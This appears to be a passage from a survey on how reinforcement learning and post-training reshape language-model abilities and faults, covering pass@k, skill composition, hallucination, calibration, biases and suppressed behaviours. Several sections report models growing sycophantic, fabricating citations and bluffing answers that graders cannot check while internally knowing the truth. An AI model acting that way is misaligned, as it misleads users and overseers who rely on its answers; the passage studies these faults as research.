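A model that solves a problem 1% of the time has a pass@256 of about 92%. At 0.1% the figure is 23%, and at 0.01% it is 2.5%. A high pass@256 therefore shows that the model can produce correct solutions, even if it almost always fails on a single attempt.

Pass@256, the chance that at least one of 256 tries is correct, can fall while single-try accuracy rises. Suppose a model solves each of two problems 1% of the time, so its average pass@256 is 92%. Training then raises the success rate on the first problem to 60% and lowers it on the second to 0.01%. Average single-try accuracy rises from 1% to 30%, but average pass@256 falls to 51%.

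Yue and colleagues found this pattern in mathematics, programming and problems with images. They compared base models, including Qwen2.5 with 7, 14 and 32 billion weights, with versions that other teams had trained by reinforcement learning. The trained models solved more problems when each model had one attempt per problem, but with tens or hundreds of attempts the base models caught up and then overtook them. On Minerva, a set of science and mathematics problems, the share solved within 128 attempts was about 9 percentage points higher for the 32-billion-weight base model than for its trained version. In one of the researchers' own training runs, accuracy on the training problems rose from 26.1% to 42.5%, while the share of problems solved within 256 attempts steadily declined.

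A base model might reach right answers by luck, so Yue and colleagues read its reasoning on the hardest problems it had solved. For 24 of 25 such problems in GSM8K, it had produced at least one solution with valid reasoning. They also found that the trained model's solutions were among the texts the base model was most likely to produce, although they checked this on only two problems. They conclude that this kind of training makes a model better at finding solutions it could already produce and doesn't teach it new ones.

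By contrast, a Qwen model fine-tuned on the written-out reasoning of DeepSeek R1, a stronger model, solved many more problems than its base model at every number of attempts. This fits the reweighting argument, since the solutions it learned from came from R1.

### What a large number of attempts can show

A comparison at large $k$ can make reinforcement learning look less useful than it is. A comment on the forum post *tsinghua paper does rl really incentivize reasoning capacity* points out that a model can produce any text with enough tries, so turning success at a very large $k$ into success on the first try is far from trivial.

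If a task takes 40 steps and a model gets each one right 70% of the time, it completes the task about once in 1.6 million attempts. If post-training raises the success rate per step to 98%, the model completes the task about 45% of the time. In principle the training has only reweighted existing behaviour, but the original model was too unreliable to use for the task, even with many retries.

Bangera and Gupta (2026), in *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind*, followed one model through 13 stages of reinforcement learning. First-try accuracy rose from 58.0% to 61.3%, and pass@256 rose from 94.5% to 96.9%. They take the rise in pass@256 as proof that the knowledge was there from the start, but by the measure Yue and colleagues used, it would count as evidence of expansion. The stronger evidence in Bangera and Gupta's study comes from simple classifiers that used the network's activity to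 detect signs of reasoning mistakes. These classifiers did about equally well at all 13 stages, so the model had apparently not formed a clearer internal picture of what a mistake is.

A fall in pass@256 is also ambiguous, because it can hide gains on individual problems. *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (2026) tracked each problem and found that during training the model became able to solve some that the base model had failed 256 times, while it stopped solving others. When the researchers restricted updates to problems with no success in eight attempts, pass@256 ended up above the base model's on difficult benchmarks. The base model may already have been able to solve some of the newly solved problems, since a problem with a true success rate of 0.1% goes unsolved through 256 attempts 77% of the time.

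*On the Primacy Bias in RLVR Training* (2026) traces both movements to how little the network's internal representations changed during reinforcement learning. The model mostly relied on features the base model already had, which favoured easy problems. Learning hard problems could extend what the model was able to solve, but it also made the model forget easier ones. If this is typical, an inherited confusion built into those representations would survive the training.

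### Training for longer

The experiments by Yue and colleagues were small compared with those of companies that now spend more computation on post-training than on pretraining. Their comparison of algorithms used 2,000 training problems. Raising the number of attempts per problem during training from 8 to 32 improved pass@k slightly, but the base model still scored higher when k was large. They left open whether much larger runs would change that.

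In *ProRL*, Liu, Diao and colleagues (2025) trained a model for much longer and on more varied tasks, keeping the penalty and resetting the reference model. The trained model beat the starting model across a wide range of $k$, and it solved some tasks that the starting model failed no matter how many attempts it had. Graphcore Research, in a summary of the paper, puts the gains at 15.7% in mathematics and 54.8% on logic puzzles.

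DeepSeek had already fine-tuned the starting model, which had 1.5 billion weights, to imitate R1's reasoning, so it had a good supply of solution methods learned from R1 to build on. Liu and colleagues also report that the size of the expansion depended strongly on how competent the starting model was and how long the training lasted. NVIDIA's *Breaking Through Reinforcement Learning Training Limits with Scaling Rollouts in BroRL* reports that the gains shrank after thousands of training steps and that performance then stalled or even fell.

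### Combining known skills

Benchmarks make it hard to tell a new skill from one the model already had but rarely used, because nobody knows exactly what the model saw in pretraining. Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))*, avoided this problem by inventing 25 text functions with meaningless names. One of them removes repeated neighbouring letters, which turns "tiheass" into "tiheas". They fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B until it could apply each function from its name alone. Then they trained it on problems in which one function acts on the output of another, and based the reward only on the final answer. The test problems combined functions that had not appeared in any combination during this stage.

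| Training after the single functions | Two functions | Three functions |
|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning on single functions | below 25% | near 0% |
| Fine-tuning on the model's own correct solutions to two-function problems | 15% | at most 2.6% |
| Reinforcement learning on two-function problems | 64% | 27% |

The model could apply what it had learned to longer problems than any it had trained on. On problems with four functions, accuracy rose from 1% to about 15%. With five functions, the trained model's lead over its starting point grew from 4 points on a single attempt to about 25 points at around a thousand attempts, whereas Yue and colleagues had seen the lead vanish as attempts increased.

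The training also changed the kinds of mistakes the model made. Before it, more than half of the wrong answers to three-function problems dealt with only one function and left out the combination. Afterwards none did, and most errors came from applying a single function incorrectly. The skill also carried over to Countdown, a puzzle about reaching a target number with arithmetic. Training on text functions alone raised accuracy on three-number puzzles from about 17% to 35% in a model that had already practised basic Countdown, but a model without that practice failed completely.

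These results don't contradict the formula, because the training built on problems the model could already sometimes solve. Given enough attempts, the original model solved many two-function problems, and the researchers discarded problems on which all 16 attempts failed. Reinforcement learning made the existing successes common, and because the model uses the same weights for every problem, it could then apply the method to longer problems that it had practically never solved before. Whether this counts as a new skill depends partly on the definition. Yuan and colleagues define a new skill as a strategy that combines existing abilities to solve previously unsolvable problems, and by that definition the model learned one. The tasks are artificial, though, and real problems seldom divide so neatly into parts.

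*How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training* (2026) used an even more controlled setting, with a model pretrained from scratch on chains of simple symbol-rewriting rules. The researchers therefore knew everything the model had seen and could check each step it took. After reinforcement learning with a reward only for the final answer, the model solved new problems that the pretrained model rarely solved even with far more attempts. The study examined steps in which the model merged several rewrites into one. According to a workshop version, *RL Post-Training Builds Compositional Reasoning Strategies*, fine-tuning the model on its own successes improved performance quickly at first, but the gains then levelled off.

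Other attempts to teach models to combine skills have failed. In *OMEGA* (2025), models often scored above 69% on separate mathematical skills after reinforcement learning on each, but in almost all cases they couldn't solve problems that needed two of the skills together. Yuan and colleagues reply that this training never rewarded combining skills, and their own model did no better after practising single functions. *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2026) similarly concludes that training on separate skills might not be enough for combined tasks, though training on combined tasks also improved the separate skills.

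That reply doesn't explain the results of *Select and Improve* (2026), which did reward models for combining calculations. The models could do each calculation separately, and they practised problems that chained three to five of them. Reinforcement learning achieved nothing unless earlier fine-tuning had included some two-part examples. With those examples, it extended the skill to longer chains. *Compositional Self-Improvement* (2026) found much the same with chains of four text functions. Reinforcement learning alone stayed below 3% accuracy. A supervised warm-up on combined problems reached about 40%, and reinforcement learning then raised that to about 50%, using half as many training tokens overall.

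### Three starting positions

Qu (2026), in *Primitives and Paths*, argues that the question of whether reinforcement learning creates new abilities has no general answer, because it depends on what the model can do beforehand. He proposes two measurements. The first is how often the model produces a complete correct solution, estimated by pass@k at the largest affordable $k$. The second is whether it can carry out each step of a solution when someone tells it which step to take and supplies the intermediate result. If $q_j$ is the success rate on step $j$, the second measure is

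$$\hat{c} = \min_j q_j$$

A model that gets the three steps of a problem right 99%, 98% and 20% of the time solves the whole problem only about 20% of the time, because one wrong step can make the solution wrong.

| Starting position | Complete solutions | Separate steps | What should help |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amplification | Within reach | Reliable | Reinforcement learning, mostly on the first try |
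| Composition-limited | Very rare | Reliable | Reinforcement learning if some attempts succeed, otherwise worked examples of combining the steps |
| Acquisition-limited | Very rare | At least one missing | Teaching the missing step first, by fine-tuning or midtraining |

In a fourth combination, a model solves problems but fails the separate steps. This suggests that the researcher has divided the problems into the wrong steps or that the model is using a shortcut. The boundaries between the combinations are gradual and depend on how many attempts the training allows.

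On this account, Yue and colleagues mostly studied models in the first position, where the base model could already solve the benchmark problems, and Yuan and colleagues studied models in the second. The failures in *Select and Improve* and *Compositional Self-Improvement* probably also belong to the second position, but with right answers too rare to turn up during training.

Qu tested the idea on five-digit strings with two operations. One moves the first digit to the end, so 52817 becomes 28175. The other adds three to the first digit, so 52817 becomes 82817. Each problem consists of two to four operations in a row, including both kinds. He gave three small models different amounts of supervised practice and then the same reinforcement learning. The table gives accuracy on a single attempt before and after reinforcement learning.

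| Supervised practice | Qwen3 1.7B | Gemma 3 1B | Qwen2.5 1.5B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moving digits only | 0% → 0% | 0% → 0% | 0% → 0% |
| Moving digits, then 300 combined problems | 0.3% → 17.2% | 0.1% → 23.4% | 0.5% → 39.9% |
| Both operations separately | 0% → 0% | 0% → 47.6% | 0% → 0% |
| Both operations, then 100 combined problems | 6.4% → 45.2% | 54.8% → 97.9% | 4.6% → 31.1% |
| Both operations, then 300 combined problems | 75.1% → 98.8% | 96.0% → 98.9% | 19.2% → 86.8% |

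The third row is the most informative. All three models carried out each operation almost perfectly, but none solved a single test problem in 64 attempts. Two of them learned nothing from reinforcement learning, but only a hundred supervised examples that combined the operations were enough to change that.

Gemma is the exception, and Qu found out why by examining its training problems. Before reinforcement learning, Gemma had solved 6 of the 2,000 training problems at least once in 64 attempts each. That could be as few as 6 successes in 128,000 attempts, or about 0.005%, but it was apparently enough for reinforcement learning to build on. So a pass@64 of zero on test problems is poor evidence that reinforcement learning will fail.

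The experiment supports the first measurement much better than the second. Models that had practised only moving digits and then 300 combined problems still scored around zero when asked to add three to the first digit on its own. Yet they did this step correctly in some complete solutions, and reinforcement learning improved them. Qu acknowledges that the second measurement, of separate steps, hasn't yet been shown to predict anything beyond what the first does. Without that measurement, the framework is close to a truism, since a method that learns from success needs some success. Qu also offers no principled way to set the thresholds, and the models and tasks are far simpler than those in commercial training.

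Even so, the distinction is useful for inherited failures. A model that sometimes works out the price of the pen correctly needs only reinforcement learning to do so reliably. A model that has learned the letters in each token and how to add, but never combines the two, may need some worked examples before rewards can help it count the r's in "strawberry". If it hasn't learned the letters, it has to be trained on them first. A developer can provide this training after pretraining, though Part 2.2 suggests that an entirely absent skill may take far more training than "fine-tuning" implies.

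All of these remedies depend on some way to recognise a right answer, and it is doubtful that one exists for many of the mistakes that models learn from people. If raters share a popular error and score the false answer one point above the true one, the reweighting formula with $\beta = 0.1$ multiplies the odds of the false answer relative to the true one by about 22,000.

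## Falsehoods, biases and overconfidence learned from human text

Raters often share a model's mistakes because the model learned many of them from what people write. Later training can correct such a mistake only if the model has also learned a better answer and the training rewards that answer.

### Popular falsehoods

For *TruthfulQA*, Lin, Hilton and Evans (2021) wrote 817 questions that some people answer wrongly because of a false belief. The questions cover subjects such as health, law and conspiracy theories. The researchers tested just over half of them on the largest GPT-3 model and dropped any that it consistently got right. An answer counted as truthful if it asserted nothing false. Even "I have no comment" qualified, so they also judged whether each answer was informative.

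One question was what happens if you smash a mirror. GPT-3 with 350 million weights replied that a mirror is a piece of glass that reflects light. The version with 175 billion weights answered that you would have seven years of bad luck. The last column of the table gives the share of informative answers that were also truthful.

| GPT-3 version | Truthful | Informative | Both | Truthful share of informative answers |
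|---|---|---|---|---|
| 350 million weights | 37.0% | 72.7% | 14.2% | 20% |
| 1.3 billion | 31.9% | 86.3% | 19.3% | 22% |
| 6.7 billion | 23.6% | 95.5% | 19.3% | 20% |
| 175 billion | 20.4% | 97.6% | 18.2% | 19% |
| 175 billion, prompt encouraging truthful answers | 58.1% | 63.3% | 21.4% | 34% |

A person with internet access gave truthful answers 94% of the time, and answers that were both truthful and informative 87% of the time.

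The largest model was the least truthful. Lin, Hilton and Evans attribute this to imitation, because a larger model is better at predicting human writing, including its superstitions. As a control, they changed one to three words in each question to turn it into ordinary trivia, and larger models did better on those questions. Rewording the original questions hardly changed the scores, so odd phrasing doesn't explain the result.

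The last column suggests that the effect of size was smaller than it looks. Small models often avoided falsehoods by saying nothing relevant, and their informative answers were true about as rarely as the largest model's. Larger models mainly differed in giving informative answers more often. However, they also did worse on a multiple-choice version, where a model can't avoid answering, so imitation probably explains part of the decline. No model did significantly better than chance on that version.

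The prompt encouraging truthfulness nearly tripled the share of truthful answers, mostly by getting the model to stop answering, and barely raised the share that were both truthful and informative. Training did more. Anthropic trained a model to behave as if a prompt asking for helpful, honest and harmless answers were always present. Without this training, its larger models were less truthful than its smaller ones, as with GPT-3, but the training reversed this trend at the largest sizes. In the tests by Chen, Perin and colleagues, the chat version of Llama 2 7B gave true and informative answers twice as often as its base model.

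It is hard to tell from this benchmark how well the newest models do, because the questions and answers have been public since 2021 and *Scalable and Reliable Evaluation of AI Knowledge Retrieval Systems* (2026) notes evidence that they have leaked into training data. A high score may therefore show only that a model has memorised the answers to the 817 questions. Still, *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) counts common misconceptions and conspiracy theories among the errors that post-training reduces. That is plausible, because most popular myths have been debunked in print many times, so a model has usually learned the right answer as well as the myth.

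### Why models invent facts

Unlike myths, many of the false statements that language models make weren't copied from any source. When Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew, it gave three different wrong dates in three attempts. Researchers call such plausible inventions hallucinations. Kalai and colleagues prove that pretraining leads to errors like this even if every sentence in the training data is true.

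Their proof compares generating statements with the easier task of judging them. Divide all plausible statements into a set $V$ of valid ones and a set $E$ of errors. Now make a test in which half the statements are valid ones drawn from the training distribution $p$ and half are errors drawn uniformly at random. A language model $\hat p$ can serve as the judge if we accept every statement to which it gives a probability above $1/|E|$. Let $\mathrm{err}_{\mathrm{iiv}}$ be the judge's error rate on this "is it valid" test, and let $\mathrm{err}$ be the probability that the model generates an error. Then

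$$\mathrm{err} \;\ge\; 2\,\mathrm{err}_{\mathrm{iiv}} - \frac{|V|}{|E|} - \delta, \qquad \delta = |\hat p(A) - p(A)|$$

where $A$ is the set of statements the judge accepts.

To see why, suppose the judge wrongly accepts a fraction $a$ of the errors and wrongly rejects a fraction $b$ of the valid statements, so that $2\,\mathrm{err}_{\mathrm{iiv}} = a + b$. The model gives each wrongly accepted error a probability above $1/|E|$, so it generates one of them with probability at least $a$. The rejected statements, valid or not, have a total probability of $b$ in the training distribution, so they have at least $b - \delta$ in the model. Valid statements make up at most $|V|/|E|$ of that, because the model gives each rejected statement a probability of at most $1/|E|$. The rest are errors, with a total probability of at least $b - \delta - |V|/|E|$, and adding this to $a$ gives the bound.

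A question about someone's birthday has 364 wrong dates and two valid responses, the right date and "I don't know", so the middle term, the ratio of valid responses to wrong ones, is about 0.5%. If the judge is wrong 10% of the time, the model's error rate is at least 19.5% minus $\delta$.

$\delta$ measures how far the model's probabilities are from the frequencies in the text, at one cut-off. If the accepted statements were too probable or too improbable overall, multiplying all their probabilities by the same factor would lower the training loss, so pretraining tends to make $\delta$ small. A model that always says "I don't know" makes no errors, but its $\delta$ is large because it predicts text very badly, so avoiding errors conflicts with what pretraining rewards.

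Some facts, like birthdays, follow no pattern that a model could learn. For these, Kalai and colleagues give a second bound, which extends a result from Kalai and Vempala's *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023). Let $N$ be the number of training examples and $\mathrm{sr}$ the share of them that state a fact found nowhere else in the data. With a probability of at least 99%,

$$\mathrm{err} \;\ge\; \mathrm{sr} - \frac{2}{\min_c |E_c|} - \frac{35 + 6\ln N}{\sqrt N} - \delta$$

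where $E_c$ is the set of wrong answers to question $c$. If 20% of the examples state a birthday that appears only once, and there are 100 million examples, a model with $\delta = 0$ gets at least 18% of such questions wrong. With only a million examples, the third term grows to about 12 percentage points and the guarantee drops below 8%.

The model can correctly recall facts it saw only once. The bound builds on Alan Turing's estimate that the share of observations seen exactly once approximates the chance that the next one will be new. If a fifth of the birthdays in a corpus appear only once, the birthdays of many equally obscure people must be missing from it, and the model can only guess those.

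More pretraining on the same kind of text won't stop these errors, but Kalai and colleagues stress that they are inevitable only for base models. A program that answers from a table of known answers and otherwise says "I don't know" would never hallucinate. Post-training therefore only has to change what the model does when it lacks a fact, such as someone's birthday, rather than supply every missing fact.

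### Grading that rewards guessing

Kalai and colleagues argue that this fault persists because of how developers test their models. If a right answer earns one point and anything else earns zero, a guess with even a 5% chance of being right scores better on average than admitting ignorance. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks they examined used this scoring.

OpenAI's companion article, *Why language models hallucinate*, gives results for two models on SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions. OpenAI's o4-mini was right 24% of the time, wrong 75% of the time, and gave no answer 1% of the time. The newer gpt-5-thinking-mini was right 22% of the time, wrong 26% of the time, and gave no answer 52% of the time. The older model was slightly more accurate, but with a one-point penalty for each wrong answer, it would score −51 per hundred questions and the newer one −4.

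The proposed solution is to put the penalty in the question. The instructions would tell the model to answer only if it is more than $t$ confident, and a wrong answer would cost $t/(1-t)$ points. A model with a probability $q$ of being right then expects

$$q - (1-q)\,\frac{t}{1-t}$$

points from answering, which is positive exactly when $q > t$. For a threshold of 90%, a wrong answer costs nine points.

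The argument assumes that developers choose their methods and models largely by benchmark scores, since the scores aren't themselves a training signal. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, the grading affects training directly because it is often also the reward. *KARL* (2026) found that a reward of 1 for right answers and 0 for everything else improved accuracy but eliminated "I don't know" responses. Changing the reward to 1 for right, 0 for abstaining and −1 for wrong made the model abstain too often. Early in training, many groups of attempts contained only wrong answers and abstentions. Abstaining earned the highest reward in those groups, so the model learned to abstain before it had learned to answer.

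A model that already answers well is easier to correct. *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills* (2025) started from the finished Qwen3-8B, which rarely abstained, and rewarded it equally for admitting uncertainty and for answering correctly. After training, the model abstained on 55.2% of one set of factual questions and 27.5% of a set of hard science questions, mostly where it would otherwise have been wrong. Its accuracy fell by less than 15% in relative terms. The training made the model guess less often but taught it few if any new facts.

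### Confidence before and after post-training

To abstain at the right times, a model needs some measure of how likely it is to be right. A model is well calibrated if, for example, the answers it gives a 70% chance of being right are right 70% of the time. Base models are often well calibrated. OpenAI's 2023 GPT-4 report showed that the base model was well calibrated on multiple-choice questions and that its calibration got worse after reinforcement learning. According to *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026), post-training can harm calibration even when it improves accuracy.

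Fine-tuning can make a model overconfident without any loss of knowledge. Suppose that on some kind of question a model's first choice is right 70% of the time and its second choice 30% of the time. The pretraining loss is lowest when the model gives them probabilities of 70% and 30%. If fine-tuning then gives one point for each right answer, choosing at random with those probabilities scores 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.58 points on average, while always giving the first choice scores 0.70. Fine-tuning therefore pushes the probability of the first choice towards 100%, though that choice is still right only 70% of the time.

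On this account, supervised fine-tuning should harm calibration less than preference learning does, because it keeps the pretraining loss. *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (2025) found this pattern in Mistral 7B. The base model and the version with only supervised fine-tuning were better calibrated than the version with added preference learning (DPO), which was significantly miscalibrated. Post-training may also make answers less stable. In *Mapping from Meaning* (2025), rewording a question changed the answers of Llama 2's chat version more than those of its base model.

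Language models seem to retain much of the information about their uncertainty. *LLMs Should Express Uncertainty Explicitly* (2026) trained a model to state its confidence after reasoning, and the model then gave low confidence for most of its wrong answers. Internal measurements suggested that the pretrained model already contained this information and that training mainly improved how the model put it into words.

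Most of the recent tests measure the confidence a model states instead of the probabilities of its tokens. The two can differ, so these results don't directly update the GPT-4 finding. But stated confidence is what users see, and its calibration has improved in some models. *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (2026) found that the correlation between confidence and the chance of being right averaged 0.94 for five reasoning models, including o3 and DeepSeek-R1, and 0.48 for the others. In *ConfidenceBench* (2026), two of 15 models were better calibrated than a human tester, though newer models weren't always better than older ones.

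Calibration differs widely between leading developers' models. *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (2026) found that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol reported about 98% confidence but was right about 82% of the time. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 was close to calibrated on clean inputs and mildly overconfident when the evidence was buried.

Overconfidence tends to be worst on hard problems. In *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?* (2026), a model estimated its chance of settling each of 87 open conjectures in geometric analysis. Its average estimate was 61.7%, and none was below 50%, but it solved only nine, or 10.3%. Its estimates still had some value for choosing between problems, since it solved three of the eight it rated at 80% to 89% and only two of the 42 it rated at 50% to 59%. A user could correct for much of this overconfidence by scaling the estimates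 down, but only after checking enough of them to know by how much.

### Human-like biases in reasoning

Most people prefer a guaranteed $3,000 to an 80% chance of $4,000, although the gamble is worth $3,200 on average. If both chances are cut to a quarter, to 25% for the $3,000 and 20% for the $4,000, they tend to prefer the larger prize. Psychologists call this the certainty effect. In *Instructed to Bias*, Itzhak, Stanovsky and colleagues (2023) gave language models such pairs of questions and measured how much more often a model chose the $3,000 when that prize was guaranteed. A score of 0 means no bias, and 1 means the strongest possible human-like bias.

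GPT-3's base model scored 0.00, a version with instruction tuning scored 0.24, and one that also had reinforcement learning from human feedback scored 0.67. Mistral 7B went from 0.03 to 0.29 after instruction tuning. These increases suggest that post-training created the bias, but the base Mistral may already have had it and just not treated the original text as a question. Its score rose from 0.03 to 0.31 when the prompt included a few unrelated choices to show the format, such as one between a white and a black shirt. The other base models' scores stayed low even with such examples.

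In *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning*, three of the same researchers, Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky (2025), later tried to separate the two sources by swapping fine-tuning data between base models. They fine-tuned two open models with different architectures, OLMo 7B and T5 11B, on each of two instruction datasets, Tülu 2 and Flan. They used three random seeds per combination and measured 32 biases. The table gives average scores for three of these biases. The framing effect is a preference for a treatment with "90% survival" over one with "10% mortality". Belief bias means judging an argument by whether its conclusion is believable, here for valid arguments.

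| Bias | OLMo, Tülu 2 | OLMo, Flan | T5, Tülu 2 | T5, Flan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Framing effect | 0.52 | 0.47 | 0.13 | 0.11 |
| Belief bias, valid arguments | −0.20 | −0.23 | 0.08 | 0.10 |
| Loss aversion | 0.19 | −0.09 | 0.17 | −0.02 |

The first two depend almost entirely on the base model, but loss aversion depends on the fine-tuning data. To compare all 32 biases at once, the researchers treated each model's scores as a point in space and used the silhouette score to test whether the points grouped better by base model or by fine-tuning data. If $a$ is a model's average distance to others in its group and $b$ is its average distance to the other group, its silhouette is $(b-a)/\max(a,b)$. A value near 1 means the groups are clearly separate, and 0 means there is no separation.

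Grouping the models by base model gave an average silhouette of 0.104, compared with 0.028 for grouping by instruction data and 0.014 for random groups. So the base model mattered more than the instruction data, but all three values are low. Two models with the same base were only about 11% closer together than two with different bases. For models with the same instruction data, the figure was about 4%.

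Some of this weakness is probably noise. For T5 fine-tuned on Flan, the score for favouring one's own group was −0.04, −0.08 and 0.67 across the three random seeds. Noise this large makes any grouping look weak, so the low silhouette scores don't prove that pretraining has little influence.

The training method could also have skewed the result. To save computation, the researchers used LoRA, which freezes the original weights and trains a smaller set of added ones. That might keep a model closer to its base than full fine-tuning would. The average bias scores of the LoRA models correlated at only 0.49 (OLMo) and 0.59 (T5) with those of the fully fine-tuned originals. However, Itzhak and colleagues found the same pattern in six fully fine-tuned versions of Llama 2 7B and Mistral 7B, with silhouettes of 0.096 for the base model and 0.014 for the data. Llama 2 and Mistral are also much more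 alike in design than OLMo and T5, so architecture is a less likely explanation.

It is harder to show that the biases themselves come from pretraining. Before tuning, OLMo's scores for the certainty effect and belief bias were all between 0.00 and 0.04. The researchers suppose that a latent bias was present and that tuning brought it out. This is possible, because the two base models scored 28.6% and 23.0% on MMLU, a four-option multiple-choice test where guessing gets 25%, and models that can barely answer such questions can't show much bias in their choices. But pretraining might also have left these models unbiased and only determined how they would respond to tuning. Swapping the data can't distinguish these explanations.

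The experiment suggests that ordinary instruction tuning won't remove biases like the framing effect by accident. But Tülu 2 and Flan are general-purpose datasets, and neither was designed to correct that bias, so the results don't show whether training aimed at such biases would remove them.

### Prejudice about dialect

Developers have aimed a good deal of training at racial prejudice. In *AI generates covertly racist decisions about people based on their dialect* (*Nature*, 2024), Hofmann and colleagues found that preference learning had reduced overt prejudice but not covert prejudice. They gave models texts in African American English or standard American English and asked about the people who wrote them. Although the prompts didn't mention race, the models associated speakers of African American English with more negative traits and less prestigious jobs. When the researchers asked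 about Black people openly, models trained on human preferences answered much more favourably.

A likely explanation is that raters compare two answers to the same prompt. They can easily mark down an insult, but they have little reason to object when an answer to one person's text suggests that the person might work as a cleaner. The prejudice becomes visible only when someone compares answers to two prompts that differ in dialect. Raters miss the framing effect for the same reason, so their choices don't correct it.

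### Faults that rewards create or strengthen

Preference learning can also directly reward faults such as sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear. A base model can already have some of this tendency, because people flatter and agree with each other in the text it learns from. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* cites work by Sharma and colleagues in which learning from human feedback made models more sycophantic. Such models adjust their confidence to match the user's beliefs, whether or not the user is right.

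Even a slight preference among raters for agreement can make a model agree with mistaken users much more often. Suppose a reward model gives 0.5 points for being correct and 0.7 for agreeing with the user. When the user is wrong, the agreeing answer scores 0.2 points higher than the correct one. Under the reweighting formula with $\beta = 0.1$, its odds rise by a factor of $e^2$, about 7.4. A model that agreed with mistaken users half the time before training would then do so 88% of the time. More training examples from the same raters would only make the estimate of their preferences more precise. The remedy has to change what earns the reward, for example by having graders check answers against a source without seeing the user's opinion.

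Fake references are a related case, because they please a reader who doesn't look them up. In *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?*, Naboulsi (2026) asked open models at different stages of training 900 questions on law, science and medicine. Fabrication rose from 4.8% before post-training to 56.7% after it. Asking for citations sharply increased fabrication in post-trained models but reduced it in three of the four base models. Across all fifteen models, the effect of asking differed by 41.5 percentage points between the two groups. A control prompt that asked only for a longer answer had a smaller effect.

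To see what a careless judge would reward, Naboulsi trained a preference model only on surface features of citations. It preferred the post-trained models' answers 86% of the time, mainly because they cited more. This doesn't prove that such rewards caused the fabrication. Before collecting the data, Naboulsi had predicted that the rise would be concentrated on questions where the incentive to fabricate was strongest, but it wasn't. The results could also be explained by models learning to do as asked, and so supplying references whether or not they know any. In either case, post-training made the models more likely to cover gaps in knowledge left by pretraining.

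Replacing human judges with a program doesn't automatically solve this. Bottman and Oblomkov (2026), in *Honesty Is a Race*, studied what happens when a program can check only one of two answers. A model has to say whether a piece of code is correct or buggy. It can support "buggy" with an input on which the code fails, and a test can confirm that. No test can fully confirm "correct", so the reward pays $b$ for that answer without checking it. A confirmed bug pays $r$. If the model's attempts to demonstrate a bug succeed with probability $p$, honesty on buggy code should pay off when

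$$\frac{p\,r}{b} > 1$$

One model, a Qwen coder with 3 billion weights, succeeded 73.5% of the time, so the reward for a confirmed bug had to be at least 1.36 times the reward for an unchecked "correct" to discourage bluffing. Across seven setups, including logic puzzles and school maths, no run above the threshold ended with the model bluffing nearly all the time. Below it, most models ended up bluffing, though some just under the threshold recovered because practice raised their success rate in time. Rewarding bug reports too much also backfired. At a ratio of 3, two code models called about half of the correct programs buggy.

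The same rule applies to "I don't know". If it earns as much reward as a right answer, as in *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills*, a model that is ever wrong does best by never answering. Qwen3-8B didn't go that far, presumably because training stopped or something else held it back. The right reward depends on how good the model is, which changes during training, so Bottman and Oblomkov suggest rewarding honest answers generously at first and reducing the reward once the model has improved. On the harder logic puzzles, this kept a model at least 67% honest with all three random seeds after the reward was reduced. The same model trained with the lower reward from the start was at most 47% honest by the end.

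They also examined the internal activity of a model that had collapsed into bluffing on the easier puzzles. Before reinforcement learning, they had fitted a simple classifier to read the right verdict from the model's activations. The classifier still worked after the collapse, so the model had kept the information but stopped reporting it.

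## Whether later training removes a behaviour or only suppresses it

A model whose answers have improved may still contain the old fault, just as Bottman and Oblomkov's bluffing model still had the right verdict in its activations. To test this, researchers have compared networks' internals before and after fine-tuning and tried to bring back behaviours that training had stopped.

### A thin wrapper around old abilities

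In *Mechanistically Analyzing the Effects of Fine-Tuning on Procedurally Defined Tasks*, Jain, Kirk and colleagues (2024) used models so simple that they knew what each one could do. They made some with Tracr, a tool that translates a short program directly into network weights. They pretrained others on strings of letters from an artificial grammar, with tasks such as counting how often a letter occurs.

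In the main experiment, pretraining taught a model mostly to count a's, and fine-tuning then taught it to count b's. In some versions of the fine-tuning data, every string had exactly one more b than a, so a model could get the right answer by counting the a's and adding one. Models that had hardly practised counting b's in pretraining seem to have done this, because they failed on strings without that pattern.

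Jain and colleagues call such an adjustment a "wrapper", because the old ability still works underneath it. Deleting 5 to 15 neurons from these fine-tuned models made them better at counting a's again and worse at counting b's. A simple classifier could still read the number of a's from the network's activity.

Retraining the models to count a's gave further evidence that later training had suppressed the ability rather than removed it. Models that had practised counting both letters in pretraining could count a's again after 100 to 1,000 steps, while those with little practice on b's took about 3,000. A control model, pretrained to count b's instead of a's, needed 4,500 steps and a larger step size, so the quick return was probably not just because counting a's is easy to learn.

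The researchers then used fine-tuning to try to delete the ability to write plot twists from language models that write short stories in simple English. They trained some models only on stories without twists, and others also went through a procedure the researchers call randomisation. The table shows how often twists appeared when the researchers retrained the models to write them. "Larger" steps are about a tenth of the pretraining step size, and "smaller" steps are about a hundredth.

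| Model | Before retraining | After 30 steps | After 300 | After 3,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Filtered stories, larger steps | 44% | 81% | 81% | 82% |
| Filtered stories and randomisation, larger steps | 12% | 56% | 69% | 75% |
| Filtered stories and randomisation, smaller steps | 12% | 44% | 81% | 81% |
| No twists in pretraining | 12% | 31% | 44% | 81% |

Filtering alone didn't even stop the twists. Randomisation reduced them to the level of a model that had never seen any, but they came back faster than that model could learn them. The samples were probably small, since nearly all the percentages in the study are multiples of one sixteenth. If each is based on 16 stories, 56% against 31% is nine stories against five. The training loss on stories with twists is better evidence. It fell within 30 to 300 steps to a level the control models never reached.

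### How GPT-2 stopped swearing

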